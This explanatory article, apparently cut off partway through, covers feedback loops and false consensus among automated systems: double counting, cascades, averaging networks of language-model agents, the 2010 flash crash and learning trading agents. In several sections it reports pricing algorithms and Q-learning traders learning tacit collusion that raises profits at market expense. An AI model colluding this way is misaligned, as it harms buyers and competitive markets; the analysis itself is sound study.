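# Self-reinforcing false beliefs in groups of AI systems

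## What a belief loop is and how one forms

A self-reinforcing false belief in a group of AI systems is an error that persists because the systems exchange information with one another. One system outputs a mistaken price, ranking or sentence. Other systems use it as input and produce outputs that agree with it. When the first system receives those outputs, they appear to confirm its original error. This can happen even when every system processes its input exactly as its designers intended.

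Economists and sociologists studied belief loops in crowds of people long before they were a concern in software. They now matter in practice because AI systems take in so much of other AI systems' output. Trading programs react to each other's orders, recommenders learn from clicks on their earlier recommendations, language models train on text generated by language models, and agents built on language models send one another messages and notes.

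An *agent* is a program that takes in information and acts or answers on its own, whether it is a trading algorithm, a recommender or a language model with tools. A *belief* is an estimate or claim, such as a value, a ranking score or a sentence in memory, that an agent stores or states and then acts on. The word implies nothing about consciousness. Researchers in this area often use human words this way. For example, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use "plans" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* to mean only that an agent's output looks like what people produce when they plan, and they say they are not claiming any human-like cognition behind it.

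In a *belief loop*, a system's output returns to it, directly or through other systems, as apparent evidence for what it already believed. *Outside evidence* is information whose content does not depend on the outputs of the systems in the loop, such as a thermometer reading or a physical count of warehouse stock. *Drift* is a growing gap between what a group of systems believes and what outside evidence would support.

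A belief loop is a kind of feedback loop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how groups of AI agents can fail, defines a feedback loop as a cycle in which a system's output becomes part of its input. The cycle can amplify the system's behaviour or dampen it. Among several agents, it usually runs through a shared environment, where each agent's action changes what the others face and their reactions change what the first agent faces next. The survey's examples include the stock-market flash crash of 2010 and a 2011 case in which two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting to each other's prices, regardless of what readers would pay, until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. According to the survey, competition also pushes firms towards automated traders that act much faster than the people overseeing them, so a loop between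 such programs can do damage before anyone reacts.

A belief loop does harm when three conditions hold together:

- outputs return as inputs;
- the systems that read them count them as independent evidence;
- outside evidence is too weak to correct the result.

If a system's outputs never return to it, its error may spread, but this doesn't make the system more confident. A returning claim also adds no confidence if the system recognises it as its own. Where outside evidence is strong and frequent, the group corrects the error before it spreads far.

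### Similar-looking cases with other causes

Several systems can make the same mistake without any loop. Ten copies of one language model may misread the same invoice in the same way because they share a fault from training. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia use the term monoculture collapse when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs, with no exchange between them. They distinguish this from conformity bias, in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them, and so arrive at a false consensus.

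An *independent baseline*, which is what the same systems conclude when they cannot see one another's outputs, helps separate the two causes. If the ten copies still misread the invoice in isolation, the error comes from the model. If most of them read it correctly alone but misread it together, the error comes from the exchange. Mixed cases are likely in practice, because agents with the same blind spot are less able to correct each other once one of them has made the error.

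Collusion can also look like a belief loop from outside, because a group of programs settles on prices that the market does not seem to justify. Hammond and colleagues use the word for unwanted cooperation in settings, such as markets, that depend on competition. They cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms in 2017; margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Intent is a poor test for distinguishing collusion from a belief loop because, as they point out, it is hard to ascribe any intent to a simple trading algorithm. A better test is whether accurate information would change the prices. Colluding programs may already have good estimates of cost and demand, and would keep their prices high even with better ones, because high prices are profitable. Programs in a belief loop would change their prices if they gave enough weight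 to a correct estimate, since their current prices are based on a wrong one.

Systems can also agree for good reasons, as when five weather stations each record frost because there was frost. This kind of agreement is the hardest to tell from a belief loop, because both can produce the same claim, from the same number of systems, with the same stated confidence. They differ in the claim's *provenance*, the record of where it came from and which systems it passed through.

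### Double counting

*Double counting* means treating several reports that stem from one source as if they were independent. A small calculation shows how much it matters.

Suppose a system starts at even odds on some claim, 1 to 1, and then receives a report that is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. The report has a likelihood ratio of 3. To update, the system multiplies its odds by this ratio, which gives 3 to 1, so this one report justifies a confidence of at most 75%.

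Now suppose the same report reaches the system through five relays, such as news summaries by five other agents that all read the original. If the system treats the summaries as independent reports, it multiplies the odds by 3 five times and gets 243 to 1, or 99.6%. That would be correct if five separate observers had each produced a report of that strength. But the system has counted one report five times, so it puts the chance that the claim is false at 1 in 244 when it should be 1 in 4.

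The same process can form a loop with only two agents. The first receives the report and states the claim at odds of 3 to 1. The second repeats the claim, and the first mistakes the repetition for a new report and moves to 9 to 1. When the second repeats the claim again, the first moves to 27 to 1. If nothing interrupts them, the two agents can reach any level of confidence from a single report.

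The damage becomes apparent when contrary evidence arrives. Each contrary report that really is independent and is as strong as the original divides the odds by 3.

| Independent contrary reports | Confidence if the system counts one source | Confidence if it counts five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 25% | 96.4% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 50% |

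A system that counted correctly needs one contrary report to return to even odds, while the system that counted five relays as separate reports needs five. After those five contrary reports, a system that counted correctly would put the probability of the claim at about 1%. Each extra relay counted this way means one more independent report is needed, and relaying a claim takes almost no effort, while producing an independent report usually takes some.

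### Drift

A group can regularly receive outside evidence and still keep a false belief if it gives that evidence too little weight. The following hypothetical numbers show how this can happen.

Suppose a group re-estimates some quantity in rounds. In each round, the exchange among the systems adds an error of *d* to the estimate, always in the same direction. The group then mixes the result with accurate outside evidence, which gets a weight *a* between 0 and 1. If the error was *e* before the round, it is (1 − *a*)(*e* + *d*) afterwards. These are equal when *e* = (1 − *a*)*d* / *a*, and the error then stops changing.

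Suppose the systems are estimating the price of a good and *d* is one dollar. With *a* = 0.5, the error settles at *d*, or one dollar. With *a* = 0.05, it settles at 19*d*, or nineteen dollars, although the systems still add only one dollar per round. The error in this case is about $7.60 after ten rounds and $17.50 after fifty. With *a* = 0, the error grows by a dollar a round for as long as the group runs. No single round moves the estimate by more than a dollar in any of these cases.

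Double counting can make *a* small. As the table shows, a system that is 99.6% confident barely shifts when it receives one honest contrary report, so in effect it gives that report very little weight. The two mechanisms can therefore reinforce each other. Relayed reports inflate the group's confidence, the group then responds less to outside evidence, and small biases can accumulate.

Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment that bears on whether real exchanges add a steady bias. They had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 tried to answer the original questions from the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The models are now old, and the requested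 style changes would tempt a human writer to drop details too. The experiment also measured the loss of facts, whereas the drift formula requires a push in one direction. Better evidence for such a push comes from an experiment by Acerbi and Stubbersfield, which Hammond and colleagues describe as very similar to theirs. It found that passing text along a chain of this kind can strengthen biases such as gender stereotypes. Both experiments used chains rather than circuits, so they show what a single pass can do to a text but not what happens when the text comes back.

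### Information cascades

Double counting is a mistake in reasoning, but careful reasoners can also end up sharing a false belief. Two economics papers from 1992 showed how this can happen through *herding*, which means following others' choices instead of one's own information.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the simplest version. A hundred people must choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. People can see what those ahead of them chose, but not what tips they had. Ninety-nine of the tips favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A arrives first.

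1. The first person goes to A, as her tip and the prior odds both suggest.
2. The second person has a tip for B. She can work out that the first person's tip was for A. The two tips cancel, the prior odds favour A slightly, and she goes to A.
3. The third person also has a tip for B. She realises that the second person would have gone to A whatever her tip was, so that choice tells her nothing. She is in exactly the second person's position, and she goes to A.

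Everyone after that reasons the same way. All hundred people eat at A without any of them making an error, even though the tips taken together make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant, added her own tip for B, and gone to B, and the rest would have done the same. Banerjee uses the term "herd externality" for the harm the second person does to the others by sensibly joining the queue.

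*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the general term for such a run of choices, an *information cascade*. A cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on her private information. The next person then learns nothing new from her choice and is in the same position, so the cascade continues.

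Their basic model can be used to calculate the probability of a wrong cascade. People decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worth having or not. Each gets a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and anyone who is undecided flips a coin. If the first two people both adopt, the third adopts even when her own signal is negative, and a cascade has begun. If only one of them adopts, the third is in the same position as the first. Cascades therefore start quickly. Even when signals are barely better than chance, the probability that none has started after ten people is below 0.1%.

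If *p* = 0.75, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 3, the same strength as the report in the double-counting example. The paper's formula then gives about an 81% chance that the group ends in the correct cascade and a 19% chance that it ends in the wrong one. A person acting only on her own signal would be wrong 25% of the time, so a thousand people watching one another do only a little better than one person alone. If they pooled their thousand signals, they would almost certainly identify the correct answer.

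This group differs greatly from one that double-counts, though, because its members know that the later choices were copies. A rational observer therefore puts the odds at about 4 to 1 after two adoptions and still does after a million. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that one public signal slightly weaker than a single private signal is enough to break the cascade and send people back to their own information. Repeated public releases help more. In their numerical example with *p* = 0.75, the chance of a correct cascade by the thousandth person rises from 81% with no releases to 86% with an average of one per thousand people, and to 98% with ten. An observer who mistook each adoption for an independent report that triples the odds would reach 243 to 1 after only five adopters, and the same public signal would barely reduce that observer's confidence.

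Who goes first also matters in the model. If the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies that decision without using their own signals. People from the third position onwards are better off when the first person is slightly less well informed than the others, because the second person then uses her own signal and the rest can learn from both.

A cascade becomes a belief loop when the early choosers see the crowd they started and choose again. In the classic model people choose once, in sequence, so the first diner never sees that crowd, but software agents that poll the same data every few seconds do choose again. The 1992 result also depends on coarse actions, such as adopting or rejecting, which limits how far it applies to these agents. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that with a continuous range of actions, behaviour generally converges on the right one,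 because small differences in choice reveal what each person knew. They also compare their model with a version in which people see one another's signals as well as their actions, and there a long enough run of contrary signals eventually changes the crowd's choice. Agents that pass along graded estimates, or the evidence itself, are therefore less prone to cascades than agents that pass along only verdicts. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, covers thirty years of this theory and finds that observing others can either pool information efficiently or block learning completely.

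### Averaging and effective sample size

Agents that exchange numbers many times over need a different model from a queue. The standard one is due to the statistician Morris DeGroot. Every agent starts with an estimate, and in each round it replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the current estimates in its network, its own included. For agent *i* the rule is

new bᵢ = wᵢ₁b₁ + wᵢ₂b₂ + … + wᵢₙbₙ

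where b₁ to bₙ are the current estimates and the weights in each agent's row add up to 1. In any connected group whose members keep some weight on themselves, repeated averaging brings everyone to the same number. That number is itself a weighted average of the estimates at the start, and the weights in it show how much each agent's original information counted in the end.

In the DeGroot model, agents repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours', which creates a belief loop. By the second round, the neighbours' estimates already include the agent's own, but the agent treats them as new information. No outside evidence enters after the start. A variant by Friedkin and Johnsen lets each agent keep some weight on its initial estimate, which limits how far the others can shift it but adds no new evidence.

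The damage in this model appears in the final weights and can be measured by *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted independent sources that would give the same accuracy as the group's actual mix of sources. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared final weights. For example, ten agents with a weight of 0.1 each have an effective sample size of 1 / (10 × 0.01) = 10.

Now suppose one of the ten is a hub. Each of the other nine puts half its weight on the hub and half on itself, while the hub puts half on itself and spreads the other half evenly over the nine. The averaging gives the hub a final weight of 1/2 and each of the others 1/18. The squares of these weights add up to 1/4 + 9/324 = 10/36, so the effective sample size is 3.6. If the true value is 100, and the hub starts at 120 while the others start at 100, the group agrees on 110, whereas a plain average would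 have given 102.

Enlarging this group does not help. With a hundred agents arranged in the same way, the effective sample size is 3.96. With a thousand it is just under 4, and it never reaches 4. A thousand such agents agreeing on an answer therefore provide about as much evidence as four independent agents.

The measure gives the number of sources the answer depends on, assuming that the agents' initial errors are independent. Agents running on the same model probably share some errors, which would make the true number even lower. The measure also doesn't show whether the sources are right, including the heavily weighted one.

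### When attention goes to the most prominent sources

In the DeGroot model, each agent takes in everything it receives from its network. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this fails for agents built on language models, because their limited context holds only part of what reaches them. The paper therefore separates what an agent could read from what influences it, and examines what happens when influence concentrates on prominent sources.

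In their model, a reader scores each source by multiplying the reader's exposure to it by the source's social power, a measure of standing that rises when influential agents read the source. A parameter they call attention width determines how sharply the reader favours high scores. If one source scores twice as high as another, it gets twice the weight at a width of 1, almost the same weight at a width of 10, and about a thousand times the weight (2 to the tenth power) at a width of 0.1.

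Their main theorem covers both extremes of attention. When attention is narrow, every other agent's top source is the same hub, and the hub's top source is one other agent, the group's effective sample size stays at 8 or below however many agents join. As attention narrows further, it approaches 2, representing the hub and the one agent it listens to. When attention is very wide and links run both ways, the effective sample size approaches the square of the sum of all agents' link counts, divided by the sum of the squares of those counts. This equals the number of agents only if all have equally many links, so widening attention does not fix the problem in a lopsided network. In a ten-agent star, where the hub exchanges messages with nine others and they with nobody else, the formula gives 18² / 90 = 3.6, the same as in the earlier example.

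The result rests on a fair number of assumptions:

- The agents' initial signals are unbiased, equally precise, and independent of one another.
- Who influences whom does not depend on what the messages say.
- The network is fixed and connected, and the pair of dominant sources is unique.
- The figure describes the long-run limit in which agents keep no weight on their initial estimates.
- The theorem describes a linear averaging model that stands in for the language models, and not the language models themselves.

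The second of these excludes many cases from the theorem, including agents that pay more attention to confident messages or to messages that agree with them. Those habits are plausible in the groups one would worry about. The phrase "however many agents join" also needs a qualification. The ceiling of 8 does not depend on the size of the group, but the condition for it depends on the largest number of sources that any one agent has. If that number grows with the group, attention must be narrower by a logarithmic factor for the guarantee to hold.

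Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far real language models can diverge from the averaging model, provided agents keep some weight on their initial estimates. The proof includes a case similar to the drift illustration. If every agent's output is off by a constant amount in each round, the gap settles at that amount divided by the weight on the initial estimates. At a weight of 0.05, the gap is 20 times the bias. The drift formula gave 19 because it added the bias before the averaging, not after. With no weight on the initial estimates, the gap grows by the same amount each round without limit.

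They then tested the predictions, mostly on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are small by 2026 standards, and repeated some tests on Llama models. In a controlled numerical estimation task with anchored agents, the bound held in all 254 combinations of settings, and the averaging model accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the groups' answers. In HiddenBench, a set of reasoning problems, each of 24 agents holds a different clue and the group must pool them. The experimenters placed a confident agent with a wrong answer at the hub. Moving from narrow to wide attention raised the group's accuracy by 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. In Werewolf, a deduction game with 16 players, the gain was 0.61. The collapse did not occur without the misleading hub. Smaller groups, down to 8 agents in HiddenBench and 6 in Werewolf, herded in the same way.

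These discussion tasks put no weight on initial estimates. The proven bound is vacuous in that setting, and Liu and colleagues state that the match between theory and accuracy there is empirical. The experimenters' software also controlled each agent's "attention" by showing it only the smallest set of peers' messages that made up 90% of its calculated influence. The experiments therefore show how narrow reading affects a group, but they don't establish that language models read that narrowly without this filtering, which would need a separate measurement.

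Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy. Each source carries a penalty that rises with the share of attention it receives, and readers discount sources with high penalties. Applied once per discussion round with narrow attention, this raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.61 in HiddenBench, but only from 0.05 to 0.18 in Werewolf, a shorter game. The basic version aims to weight every source equally, which is best when all are equally reliable. The scheme can also aim for unequal weights, but only if someone knows which sources are more precise.

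## The 2010 flash crash, when trading programs read volume as liquidity

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss in under half an hour. One automated program was selling at a pace that depended on how much others traded, and its sales helped increase their trading. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading. All times here are New York time.

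The false belief was about *liquidity*, the market's capacity to absorb a sale without a large fall in price. Traders can't observe liquidity directly, so they estimate it from quantities such as volume, the number of contracts that change hands, and depth, the number of contracts in buy or sell orders waiting to be filled. Volume and depth usually rise and fall together, but on 6 May volume soared while depth on the buying side collapsed.

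### How the loop ran

Worries about Greek government debt had already unsettled the market when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual-fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The seller owned shares and wanted to protect itself against a fall in their price. The regulators did not name it, but Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial of Kansas.

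The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". This kind of rule has a sensible purpose, which is to sell more when the market is busy and less when it is quiet. In an earlier sale, the company had used both manual trading and programs that also took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

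The program's speed depended on trading volume. On the three previous days, traders exchanged an average of about 5,900 E-mini contracts a minute. At that rate, a program selling 9% of volume would have needed about two hours and twenty minutes to finish. Finishing in twenty minutes required roughly seven times that volume. The extra trading was partly a response to the news from Europe and partly a response to the program itself.

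The feedback loop had four steps, each involving a different mistaken estimate. The regulators described the trades, and explaining those trades in terms of beliefs is an interpretation.

1. **The program sold.** If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, the program acted as if the market could absorb 900 more.
2. **High-frequency traders bought.** These firms' programs trade many times a second and hold contracts only briefly, so they rely on finding another buyer soon at a similar price. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, but there were too few long-term buyers to take them.
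3. **High-frequency traders sold to one another.** Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Each trade looked like demand, although the buyers as a group were keeping almost nothing.
4. **The program sold faster.** It treated the resales as further evidence that the market could absorb contracts, and sent more orders.

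The fourth step involves double counting. A contract that passes through five traders adds five to the volume, though it has yet to reach anyone who wants to keep it. Kyle, an economist who studied the trading records, also writes in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* (2014) that this "hot potato" trading sped up a sale whose pace was tied to volume.

If each contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of volume in the next minute, counting both the sale and any resales, the program sells another 0.09*k* contracts in response. If *k* is 5, the program sells about 1.8 times as fast as it would in response to outside volume alone, because 1 / (1 − 0.45) is about 1.8. If *k* stays above about 11, each round of selling is larger than the last. Estimating *k* from real trades requires statistical methods that separate trades made in reaction to other trades from those prompted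 by news. The regulators based their case on the sequence of events instead.

Better evidence about liquidity existed, but few traders could see it. In the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, said that orders to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to below 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Only 15,000 were left by 2:40, and roughly 1,000 about four minutes later. Yet the number of orders close to the current price stayed stable for most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices remained narrow. The exchange published only the orders within ten price steps of the last trade, so programs monitoring the public feed had little sign of how few buy orders remained at lower prices.

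### The five-second pause

From 2:41 to 2:45:27 the E-mini fell by more than 5%. At 2:45:28 a Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) safeguard called Stop Logic automatically stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Stop Logic halts trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. A stop order is a standing instruction to trade once the price reaches a set level. When a fall triggers one stop order to sell, the sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next.

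During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. It then reopened the market with an auction, as it does at the start of each day. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the E-mini soon began to rise.

The five-second pause did not correct the selling program, which measured volume over a one-minute window and went on selling until about 2:51. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and sold the other 40,000 or so afterwards, mostly into a rising market. But longer-term buyers were now taking the contracts, so a sale no longer had to set off a string of resales. The circuit therefore probably broke at the third step.

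It's hard to say how much the pause contributed to the recovery. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, credited the five seconds with letting traders supply the orders that reversed the fall. *The Flash Crash*, an early draft of a study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010), put more weight on price: fast traders passed contracts among themselves until the price was low enough to attract long-term buyers. Both explanations could be true. The recovery began immediately after the pause, but prices were also low by then, and there is no comparable crash without a pause that would help separate the two effects.

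### How the fall reached individual shares

The fall had been spreading to shares before the pause. When the E-mini became cheap compared with the shares in the index, firms that profit from price differences between markets bought E-minis and sold the shares, or sold SPY, a fund that holds them. Their trades moved some of the selling from futures into the stock market.

Individual shares collapsed separately after 2:45, while the E-mini was already recovering. Berman and his colleagues interviewed the firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell, and found that many had pulled back because prices had moved past their internal risk limits or because they doubted their data. The firms could not safely trade on erroneous prices, and many did not want to trade even if the prices were real. In this part of the crash, the programs and their operators couldn't tell whether a price was real,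 and by withdrawing they made the next price less reliable. They mostly held no firm false belief about what shares were worth.

Shares in Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, went from down 23% to down 36% in one minute, as almost 500,000 of them changed hands. They then rose by more than 25% in five minutes. For some other shares, the only remaining orders were *stub quotes*, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Firms post these to meet a duty to quote a price and never expect anyone to accept them. Automatic orders to sell at the best available price were filled at those prices. Between 2:40 and 3:00, there were over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

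### What the traders' positions show

In the 2017 version of *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of E-mini trades from over 15,000 accounts. They first used the three days before the crash to identify accounts that bought and sold throughout the day while holding little. They called the sixteen most active of these High Frequency Traders and the others Market Makers. Each account kept its label on 6 May, even if it behaved unusually during the crash.

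High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and Market Makers never held more than 1,500. Both amounts were very small compared with the sale of 75,000 contracts. In the minutes before the crash, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. Most of the difference went to a group that could hold more contracts, probably because its members were selling shares at the same time.

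The researchers then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price from second to second. High Frequency Traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling, and this pattern did not change during the crash, though the pattern for Market Makers did. This suggests that the most active programs could take part in the loop without malfunctioning. They followed their usual pattern in a market that lacked long-term buyers. Their share of the day's volume fell from 34% to 29%, but they traded many more contracts than usual because total volume more than doubled.

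The study can't establish what caused the crash. Prices and traders' holdings influence each other, and Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the correlation between them. Their data also include only completed trades, so they can't show who reduced market depth by cancelling orders or no longer placing them. The 2010 draft went further, concluding that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse.

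### Two challenges to the official account

CME Group objected to the attention the selling program received. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest, the program accounted for less than 5% of sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising, and other traders did not know the size of the order. CME Group also maintained that its markets and controls had worked properly throughout, which it had an obvious interest in claiming.

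The program's share was low partly because its rule targeted 9% of the previous minute's volume, so its share of current volume fell below 9% whenever trading sped up. If volume doubled from one minute to the next, its share would be 4.5%. Berman replied that the order mattered because it affected other traders, whose reactions took several minutes to develop. His account fits a feedback loop, in which most of the volume comes from such reactions.

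According to CME Group's figures, long-term sellers together sold more than 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, and the program's 35,000 were less than half of that. The program therefore did not push the price down by itself, and bad news may have played a larger role. Nanex, a market-data company, argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that the program placed half of its orders this way and sold the other half immediately at the market price.

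The other challenge came from a criminal case. In 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from London, with *spoofing*, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes his method. His program placed several very large orders to sell E-minis and kept moving them to stay a few steps away from the current price, where nobody was likely to accept them. On 6 May it ran for over four hours and changed its orders more than 81,000 times. Shortly before he cancelled them, they made up 20% to 29% of all waiting sell orders.

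Sarao admitted in a settlement that his orders had contributed to an extreme imbalance between buyers and sellers. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports only that his trades "may have contributed" to the crash. He received a year of home detention after the Justice Department asked the judge to spare him further prison time.

If other programs counted Sarao's orders as real supply, they started the afternoon with false information he had planted. This could help explain why buyers were already leaving. It explains the final plunge less well, because he cancelled the orders at 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. The court also found that he had manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days, and none of those days had a crash like this one. So his orders are best seen as one possible cause of the thin market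 in which the loop ran.

### The false tweet of April 2013

A shorter crash three years later began with a false report. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 fell by about 1% within minutes, briefly erasing some $136 billion in market value. The news agency and the White House denied the report, and prices returned to their earlier level almost at once.

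In the 2013 fall, programs that scan news for alarming words probably sold because of the false message, and others probably sold because prices were falling. The programs amplified the error but did not create it. A news-reading program without access to other traders' orders would still have sold, because the false claim came from a source it treated as reliable. In 2010, by contrast, the E-mini seller would have sold more slowly without the volume that its own sales generated. A denial could end the 2013 fall because there was a specific statement to deny, whereas in 2010 nobody had made a false statement about any company that could be retracted.

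A small loop may still have formed in 2013. A trader who saw the tweet and then saw prices drop could have taken the drop as confirmation of the tweet, although the tweet had caused it.

### Why prices recovered, and the circuit breakers since

Prices recovered quickly in 2010 because traders had plenty of outside evidence once they had time to use it. Procter & Gamble's factories, sales and debts had not changed between 2:40 and 2:47. Investors who valued the company on those facts could see that it was a bargain at 36% less, and their purchases pushed the price back up. Traders could also check whether their data feeds were faulty and whether any news explained the fall. The selling program could not correct itself this way because, unlike a trader that learns, it followed a fixed rule. It stopped when it ran out of contracts to sell.

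Regulators responded by giving people more time to make these checks. *Circuit breakers* are rules that halt or restrict trading after a large price move. The existing market-wide breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies, but the index fell only about 9% at its worst. Firms had their own safeguards, but Berman pointed out that these took effect at different times, so some firms withdrew while others kept trading. In mid-2010 the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a share on all exchanges if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Later that year it banned stub quotes.

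Two new systems, both also trials at first, took effect on 8 April 2013, replacing this rule and the old market-wide breaker. The false tweet came fifteen days later, and the 1% drop that followed was far too small to trigger the market-wide halt.

| System | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide breaker | S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15-minute halt, unless the fall comes after 3:25 p.m. |
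| Market-wide breaker | S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous day's close | Trading ends for the day |
| Limit up-limit down, for individual shares | Price reaches a band around its average over the last five minutes, usually 5% for large companies | No trades outside the band; a five-minute pause if the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds |

The SEC made the rules for individual shares permanent in 2019 and the market-wide rules permanent in 2022. The market-wide breaker has stopped trading on four days, all in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On three of those days the S&P 500 closed down by more than the 7% that had triggered the halt. The evidence from outside the market was bad, so the extra time gave investors no reason to reverse the fall.

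Pauses can also remove information that other traders need. On 24 August 2015, the rules for individual shares triggered nearly 1,300 pauses, many of them in funds that hold baskets of shares. With some shares paused and others trading, firms found it harder to work out what a fund was worth, and therefore to correct its price.

A slow error may never trigger the rules for individual shares, because the price band moves with the average price of the last five minutes. A loop that pushed a large company's price down by 1% every five minutes would stay inside the band, yet the price would fall by more than 11% in an hour.

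## Trading agents that learn a wrong estimate and stop testing it

The selling program of 2010 followed a fixed rule and could not learn from its own sales. A trading agent that learns can adjust after every trade, but the prices it learns from partly reflect its own orders and those of other agents. If an agent comes to underrate a good strategy, it stops using that strategy and gets no more results that could correct the estimate. This loop is far slower than a flash crash. In the main simulations, the agents needed at least twenty million rounds of trading to settle on their strategies.

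### How the agents learn

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a numerical reward such as a trading profit, and adjusts its estimate of what the action is worth. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, used a simple and common version called Q-learning. Each agent keeps a table of estimates, one for every combination of situation and action. After acting, it updates a single entry:

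new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate in the new situation)

The forgetting rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest result counts. The discount factor ρ sets how much future profits count relative to present ones. All other entries in the table stay the same, so an agent learns nothing directly about actions it does not take.

The agents sometimes *explore*, acting at random to collect results on every action. Otherwise they *exploit*, choosing the action with the highest estimate. Dou and colleagues made exploration frequent at first and then reduced it towards zero. They calculated that the agents tested each order size about 1.3 million times through random exploration alone.

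A constant forgetting rate, α, discards most of the information from past results. In the main simulations α was 0.01, so a result loses 1% of its remaining weight each time the agent updates the same entry, and after 500 updates it has less than 1% of its original weight. The effective sample size of the profit part of the estimate is (2 − α) / α, or 199, however many results the agent has seen.

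### A market with two informed agents

The simulated market extends a model that Kyle published in 1985, long before he studied the flash crash. In each period, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, whose true value becomes known at the end of the period. There are four kinds of participant:

- Two informed agents know the true value and choose among 15 order sizes. Neither sees the other's orders.
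- Noise traders place random orders.
- Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's usual value and sell when it is above, without trying to work out its present value.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the agents and the noise traders. It sets a price using data from the last 10,000 periods, weighing pricing errors against the cost of holding stock.

When the asset is worth more than usual, both agents gain by buying, but each purchase raises the price for both. Suppose the asset is worth $12 more than usual and each unit the agents buy raises the price by $1. Under Dou and colleagues' formulas, competing agents would buy 4 units each, while agents in a cartel, which maximises joint profit, would buy 3 each.

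| Orders | Price rise | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy 3 | $6 | $18 each |
| Both buy 4 | $8 | $16 each |
| One buys 4, the other 3 | $7 | $20 for the larger order, $15 for the smaller |

Each agent earns more by buying 4 than by buying 3, whatever the other agent does, but both earn more if both buy 3 than if both buy 4. The smaller orders also leave the price $6 below the true value, compared with $4 under competition.

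In the simulations, the agents learned to place smaller orders than competing traders would, which raised their profits. Dou and colleagues found two separate causes, price triggers and learning bias.

*Price triggers* appeared when there was little noise trading and there were many information-insensitive investors. Under these conditions, the last price is a good indicator of how much the agents bought. The agents learned to place small orders after a modest price movement and large orders after a strong one, so an agent that bought more than usual set off a costly period of competition. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the agents' information, the excess profit disappeared.

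The agents do not need a false belief to behave this way. Numerical tests suggested that neither agent could do better by slightly changing its own strategy, so more accurate estimates would probably not change either agent's orders. By the test given earlier, this is collusion rather than a belief loop.

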